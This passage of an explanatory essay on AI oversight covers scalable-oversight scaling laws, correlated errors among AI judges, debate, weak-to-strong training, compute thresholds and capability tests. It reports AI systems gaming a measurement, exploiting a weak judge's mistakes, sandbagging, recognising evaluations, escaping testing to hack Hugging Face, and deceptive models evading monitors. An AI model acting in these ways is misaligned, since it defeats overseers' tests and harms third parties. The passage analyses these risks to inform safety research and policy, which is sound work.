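When the slopes are unequal, the head start also changes along the chain. It grows in games where the overseer's slope is steeper and shrinks in Backdoor Code, so later steps in that game are harder than earlier ones. The researchers' online summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that the estimated chance of success in their games falls quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points.

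Developers would also have to repeat the chain for each new generation of models. If each chain fails with probability p and a single failure is permanent, their chance of still being in control after k chains is (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, that falls to one half after 69 chains.

### How reliable the estimates are

No two models in the study were 400 points apart, so the success rates come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data, which assumes that neither side's skill levels off. Chatbot Arena scores are also only a rough guide to ability, because they measure which answers people prefer. Engels and colleagues suspect that this is why some models' results in the counting game didn't fit the curve.

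The experiments ended in April 2025, and the highest-rated models were versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Models have become far more capable since then, so the slopes could be quite different now. The adversaries also deceived only because they were instructed to. Training a model to win these games might make it much better at them, but Engels and colleagues couldn't do that with closed models.

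Later work questions whether a more capable model is always a better overseer. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as safety monitors on a task that a 20-line program could do perfectly by checking for a type mismatch. In the easiest version, the models were right 60.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The more capable models did not do detectably better, though with only nine models, the experiment could have detected only a strong relationship between capability and accuracy. When told what to compare, the models were right almost every time. The paper concludes that most of the shortfall came from not knowing what to look for, although it leaves 16.2 percentage points unexplained.

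Multiplying probabilities assumes that the steps are independent. In the four-step chain above, each step succeeds 76% of the time. The whole chain would also succeed 76% of the time if every step failed on the same cases, but only 4% of the time if no two steps failed on the same case. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, so their results don't show where a real chain would fall in this range.

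The rule also treats a model that passes a check as a trustworthy overseer. An overseer wins one of these games by catching or containing an adversary, which doesn't make the adversary honest. A deceptive model that behaved well during its check could then oversee the next model.

### Models that make the same mistakes

In a chain, where every step has to succeed, shared mistakes can help. In a panel of judges, where one alert judge might be enough, they do harm. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. Their measure compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

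similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two judges each get 90% of yes-or-no cases right. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they would agree in 82% of cases by chance. If they actually agree in 91%, their similarity is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could be, or 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Both are then wrong in 5.5% of cases, so adding the second judge cuts the failure rate from 10% to 5.5% rather than to 1%. For questions with more than two answers, the measure also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

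Goel and colleagues found that, among popular frontier models, more capable models make more similar mistakes. This is a correlation measured on ordinary mistakes on test questions, so an adversary looking for shared blind spots could do more harm than it suggests. If the trend continues, adding another AI judge will help less as models become more capable.

Nine models also judged other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for the accuracy of the models they judged. One judge from the Qwen family scored a smaller Qwen model at 71% and a more accurate Llama model at 67%. Using a different model as the judge therefore doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

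*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared panels of three and seven AI judges. After reading a debate, panels of three reached the right answer by majority vote 53.8% of the time and panels of seven 56.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the researchers had told about half the judges to start with a true belief about the topic and the rest to start with a false one. This kept the votes close to a tie, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding judges without assigned beliefs would help.

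Mixing different models in one panel made more difference than adding judges. Seven judges drawn from five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% accuracy after discussing the debate with each other. Seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. Minority judges who were right gave up their answer more often than those who were wrong in the panels of copies, but less often in the mixed panels.

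### Learning from a weaker teacher

A weaker overseer can also try to train a stronger model instead of catching it. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trains on answers from a weaker one. The strong model was often more accurate than its teacher. Goel and colleagues later repeated this with 12 pairs of models and found larger gains when the teacher and student differed more. They think the student benefits from combining its own knowledge with the teacher's, so this benefit would also shrink as models become more alike.

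Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered. This share is 0 if the student does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it could with correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a 2026 experiment with two Qwen models of about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. A group of Claude agents then worked for five more days, for about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

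The task suited automation because the agents could measure their progress, but Anthropic also reports that the agents found unexpected ways to game the measurement. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement disappeared in production. The experiment also had no adversary. A student that learns well from a flawed teacher shows that weak supervision can bring out a model's abilities, but a deceptive student could learn where the teacher makes mistakes and exploit them.

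Methods for overseeing stronger models have rarely been used outside research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using such protocols in production.

### Weak judges and stronger debaters

Debate is guaranteed to produce the right answer only under theoretical assumptions about the judge and the debaters, so experiments test how well it works with real ones. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, found little or no benefit when the judge could see everything the debaters could. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from retrieving evidence rather than exposing bad reasoning.

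Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied the harder case, where nothing is hidden. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a grid puzzle, a second copy of that model criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with letting the proposer argue alone, adding the critic raised the judge's score for recognising both right and wrong solutions by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two.

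The gap in general ability between debater and judge didn't explain which pairs benefited from debate. In one pair, the debater could solve 73.7% of the programming problems and the judge 65.2%, and debate helped. In another, the figures were 67.7% and 59.0%, almost the same gap, but debate didn't help. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. If the pattern holds, though, a relative bound stated only in terms of general ability would leave out the two conditions that matter most.

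Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments before human and AI judges who knew less than it did. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall wasn't statistically significant. The human result is encouraging, but people who are still wrong 42% of the time after a debate are far from a reliable safeguard.

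Debate may be more useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker Gemini model that never changed. When the weaker model judged solutions without help, the stronger one soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the stronger model also played a critic that attacked each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when an answer checker replaced the judge.

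This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's attacks. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. Competition between the two sides exposed this weakness in the judge but didn't remove it.

### What would count as a security parameter

A security parameter for these games would be a number that the overseer can raise using few extra resources, with each increase cutting the odds of failure by the same factor. In Elo terms, each increase would add a fixed number of points to the overseer's rating. An increase worth 120 points would halve the odds of failure, like adding one bit to a cryptographic key. If the adversary then gained 400 points in the game, the overseer would need only 3.3 more increases to offset the gain.

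Improving the overseer's general ability can raise its rating, but it doesn't meet this standard because it takes resources comparable to those needed to improve the adversary. The head start could meet the standard if someone found a way to keep increasing it with few resources. Engels and colleagues recommend designing games that favour the overseer from the start and in which its skill rises faster than the adversary's. That is useful advice, but choosing a better game is a single improvement that the overseer can't repeat at will.

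The number of debate rounds is another candidate. Kenton and colleagues found that the stronger model exploited an even weaker judge sooner, but that one more round of debate made up for the weaker judge. Elasky and colleagues, who did no training, found that extra rounds made no difference and that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. The two results are compatible because arguments that don't change a verdict might still improve training. But the success of one extra round doesn't show that a second or a tenth would help as much.

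A direct test would keep the same two models and vary only the proposed parameter, which could be the number of judges, rounds or checks. If the log odds of failure fell linearly as the parameter rose, each equal increase would add the same number of bits of security. Researchers would then have to train the adversary against the strengthened overseer and repeat the test with more capable adversaries. If the line flattened, the adversary would have found a weakness shared by the extra judges or rounds.

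Very low failure rates would still be hard to confirm. Even 30,000 independent games without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one in 10,000. To claim a rate of one in 2^40, researchers would need an argument for why each increase keeps reducing the failure rate by the same factor.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a protocol with the right form for such an argument. A person accepts a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each of which has a bounded chance of passing a false claim. The bound must hold for every model the person might face, whatever happened in the earlier checks. The colour-blind judge's hidden coin flips provide such a bound, but a win rate measured against today's models doesn't, because a more capable adversary could do better.

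## Compute thresholds and capability tests: fixed limits on the model

If a more capable adversary could do better against any overseer tested so far, an obvious response is to limit the adversary's capability. Lawmakers and AI companies both use absolute bounds for this. Lawmakers have set thresholds for the computation used to train a model, and companies test whether a finished model can do particular harmful things.

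### What the legal thresholds trigger

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training from the number of chips and the length of the run, but they can test a model's abilities only once the model exists.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model above a threshold of 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models,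 block market access*).

The usual American threshold, 10^26 operations, comes from a 2023 executive order that required developers to report larger training runs to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same number. The law counts the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting.

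Neither the EU nor California forbids training above the threshold. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks, so that lawmakers don't have to choose between acting too early and acting too late. Such a threshold only separates models that need scrutiny from those that don't. It can do this without being exact, but it fails if dangerous models fall below it.

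### How the same capability gets cheaper

Better training methods let developers reach a given level of capability with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They began by placing 179 models on a single scale, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. In their statistical model, an AI of capability C gets a score of

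σ(α(C − D))

on a benchmark of difficulty D. Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α controls how steeply the score rises. An AI whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the same benchmarks, the method can also compare models that had none in common. It puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

Ho and colleagues then assumed that capability depends on training compute F as

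C = k × ln F + b,

where b measures the quality of the training methods. Models from one family share the same methods, so comparing its small and large models gives k. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. A developer who only wants to keep C constant can therefore reduce ln F by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, each year. That divides the compute by e^1.77, which is about 6.

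At this rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. One of the three families had a rate of 4 and another had a rate of 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no gain) to 50. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about 3. The table applies several of these rates to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

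| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | Time until a 10^25 threshold misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20 times | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |
| 50 times | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The calculation assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. If so, the compute needed for a given capability might fall more slowly the lower it gets.

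Some people have proposed international agreements that would go further than these laws and cap training compute. Even if everyone obeyed such a cap, models would keep improving. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods add about 0.3 units of capability a year at fixed compute, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The leading models have gained about 0.55 units a year in total, so by the central estimate, models under a cap would still improve at a little over half the recent pace.

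Inspectors would also have to watch more and more hardware. Suppose one chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages at 40% of its peak speed. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days, which is hard to hide. A run of 2.8 × 10^24 takes about 800 chips for the same time. Each reduction in a compute threshold therefore adds developers and computers to check, which lengthening a key does not.

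### Leading models below 10^26

Some leading models are already below the American threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. He adds that outside estimates have usually been too high. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), reports that Anthropic has clarified that its figure already includes reinforcement learning.

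The threshold has also missed a serious incident. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 didn't cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish blames the law's reliance on the compute threshold, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

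On the forum, backslashN worries that unmonitored computers may already be enough to train dangerous models, or may be soon. A commenter replies that "most" leaves room for exceptions and that Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, may well have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how a threshold can miss many leading models and still catch the most capable ones for a while.

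Developers could also limit quantities other than compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Each lab would commit not to pass a given limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Because the limit would move only as oversight improved, the proposal is closer to a relative bound than the legal thresholds are.

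Kaplan welcomes the idea but objects that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives his examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone might also push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Kaplan would instead evaluate what finished models can do, how well they can escape monitoring, and how much of model development AI already does.

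### Arguing that a model can't do the harm

An inability argument is the claim that a model is safe because it couldn't cause a catastrophe even with every restriction removed. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out what a developer has to show. In one of their examples, the feared outcome is that terrorists use an AI to make a biological weapon by asking a chatbot for detailed instructions. The argument has six steps:

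1. A red team, whose members play the attackers, lists the strategies that could lead to the outcome.
2. The red team designs safe proxy tasks, such as answering more than half of a set of questions about bioweapons correctly. A model that can't do the tasks must also be unable to carry out the strategies.
3. The model fails the tasks, even after the developer trains it on examples of people doing them.
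4. This training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. The model won't gain the ability while it is in use.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies compared with malicious users and the AI itself.

Only the third step is a test result, and the others need separate evidence. Passing a proxy task shows that a model can do that task, but a model may fail despite having the ability. Tests therefore give a lower limit on what a model can do, while the safety argument requires an upper limit.

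Cryptographers are in a similar position when they rate a scheme by the best known attack. But a cipher stays the same while people study it for years, whereas developers often replace an AI model within months.

Clymer and colleagues suggest compensating with a margin of safety, by showing that the model fails even easier versions of a dangerous task. They consider the argument strong when the margin is large, and cite GPT-2, from 2019, as a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they rate its scalability as weak, because an AI that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise expects early safety cases to rely on inability and later ones to need other arguments.

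The next kind of argument in Clymer and colleagues' sequence is control, the claim that the model can't cause a catastrophe given the safeguards around it. Developers still have to run tests, but now to find out whether the model can get past a monitor rather than whether it can help make a weapon. The red team has some advantages here, since it knows how the safeguards work, can retry its attacks and can use AI to help. Clymer and colleagues doubt that this would be enough against an AI that can plan better than anyone on the red team.

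### Biology: three judgments about different models

Questions about bioweapons test knowledge, but making a weapon also takes practical skill. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a more realistic test. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with a model's help and some without, and researchers measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate.

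In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

This is better evidence than a quiz, but a trial that finds no significant difference may still have missed a real one. Suppose a hypothetical trial has two groups of about 76 people each, and 30% succeed without AI. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if AI raised the success rate to about 52%. A smaller improvement could easily go unnoticed, yet it would matter if many people made the attempt.

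The trial also can't show how much later models could help the same novices. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching its lower threshold, which concerns existing chemical or biological weapons, so the company can no longer rely on an inability argument for those weapons. This doesn't contradict the trial, which tested models more than a year older on a narrower question. It also doesn't prove that Opus 5.5 could get a novice through the laboratory work, because a company can treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out.

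Anthropic's higher threshold concerns novel weapons. In November 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance. A successor would need a new judgment, and Mythos 5.2 itself might need one if someone gave it better tools or more training.

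### Why a test can underestimate a model

Testers may fail to bring out an ability that a model has, which is called incomplete elicitation. Better prompts and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in stages) can greatly raise a model's score, and users will probably find some that the red team missed. Training on examples helps, but Clymer and colleagues write that it can fail if there are too few examples, if the training goes wrong, or if the model can do the task by a different method from the one in the examples.

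These failures can happen with an honest model, but a deceptive one might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The training in the third step is partly a defence against this, since it can bring out an ability the model was hiding. Clymer and colleagues warn that a sufficiently advanced AI might be able to resist this training. An inability argument then rests on two claims, that the model can't do the harmful task and that it couldn't hide the ability if it had it.

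A model has to recognise a test to sandbag only when it matters. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of how a model chooses to behave. This doesn't mean that the model was certain, or that it behaved differently as a result. The figure also doesn't measure sandbagging on tests of ability, such as those for biology.

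How much this matters depends on how often the model has the same thought in ordinary use. Suppose a deceptive model misbehaves only when the thought doesn't occur to it, and it misbehaves in 4% of test cases. If the thought occurs in 90% of ordinary cases, the model misbehaves in the other 10%, and the tests understate the problem by a factor of 2.5. If the thought occurs in only 5%, the model misbehaves in 95%, and the tests understate the problem by a factor of about 24.

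The grantmaker Open Philanthropy has argued that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role governments and companies expect of them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has found that the problem is growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

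### How much warning repeated tests need

Defenders of thresholds and tests can argue that the limits need not be permanent. Regulators can lower a compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, and developers can test every new model. NIST similarly revises its recommended key lengths as attacks improve. The argument holds if each revision takes effect before the old limit fails.

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold, but the European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object and can extend that to six. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls by a factor of 2.4 in six months. In California, a state department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to act for them to take effect.

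Regulators can allow for the delay by setting the threshold lower than they need today. Suppose they want to cover a capability that now takes 10^26 operations, and their next revision will take effect in 18 months. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the threshold should be 10^26 / 6^1.5, or about 6.8 × 10^24. If efficiency improves twentyfold a year, it should be about 1.1 × 10^24. The lower threshold would be safer, but it would also cover many more models that pose little danger.

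Regulators would also need to notice when progress speeds up. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and found that it usually detected a doubling in the pace within two to three months. But it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when there was none, and a regulator who waits for better evidence loses some of the warning time.

For capability tests, a developer has to set an alarm level below the dangerous one. The gap must be at least as large as the progress expected over the time between tests plus the time needed to respond. If a developer tests every three months and needs six months to build new safeguards, progress of 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale requires a gap of at least about 0.41 units. If progress becomes twice as fast, the gap must double.

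Average rates can also hide sudden jumps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 1.81 on the scale, and OpenAI's o1-mini, released that September, scores 2.16. That 0.35-unit difference equals almost eight months of average progress but came in less than three months. If a developer's last model had been just below the alarm level, a jump of that size would leave about six weeks to build safeguards that take six months. The scale measures general ability, so a particular dangerous ability could rise faster or slower.

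A test before each release also comes too late to prevent harm that happens earlier. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face after escaping from a test, and developers often use new models internally before selling them. Safeguards therefore have to be in place before the first test, when the developer can only forecast what the new model can do.
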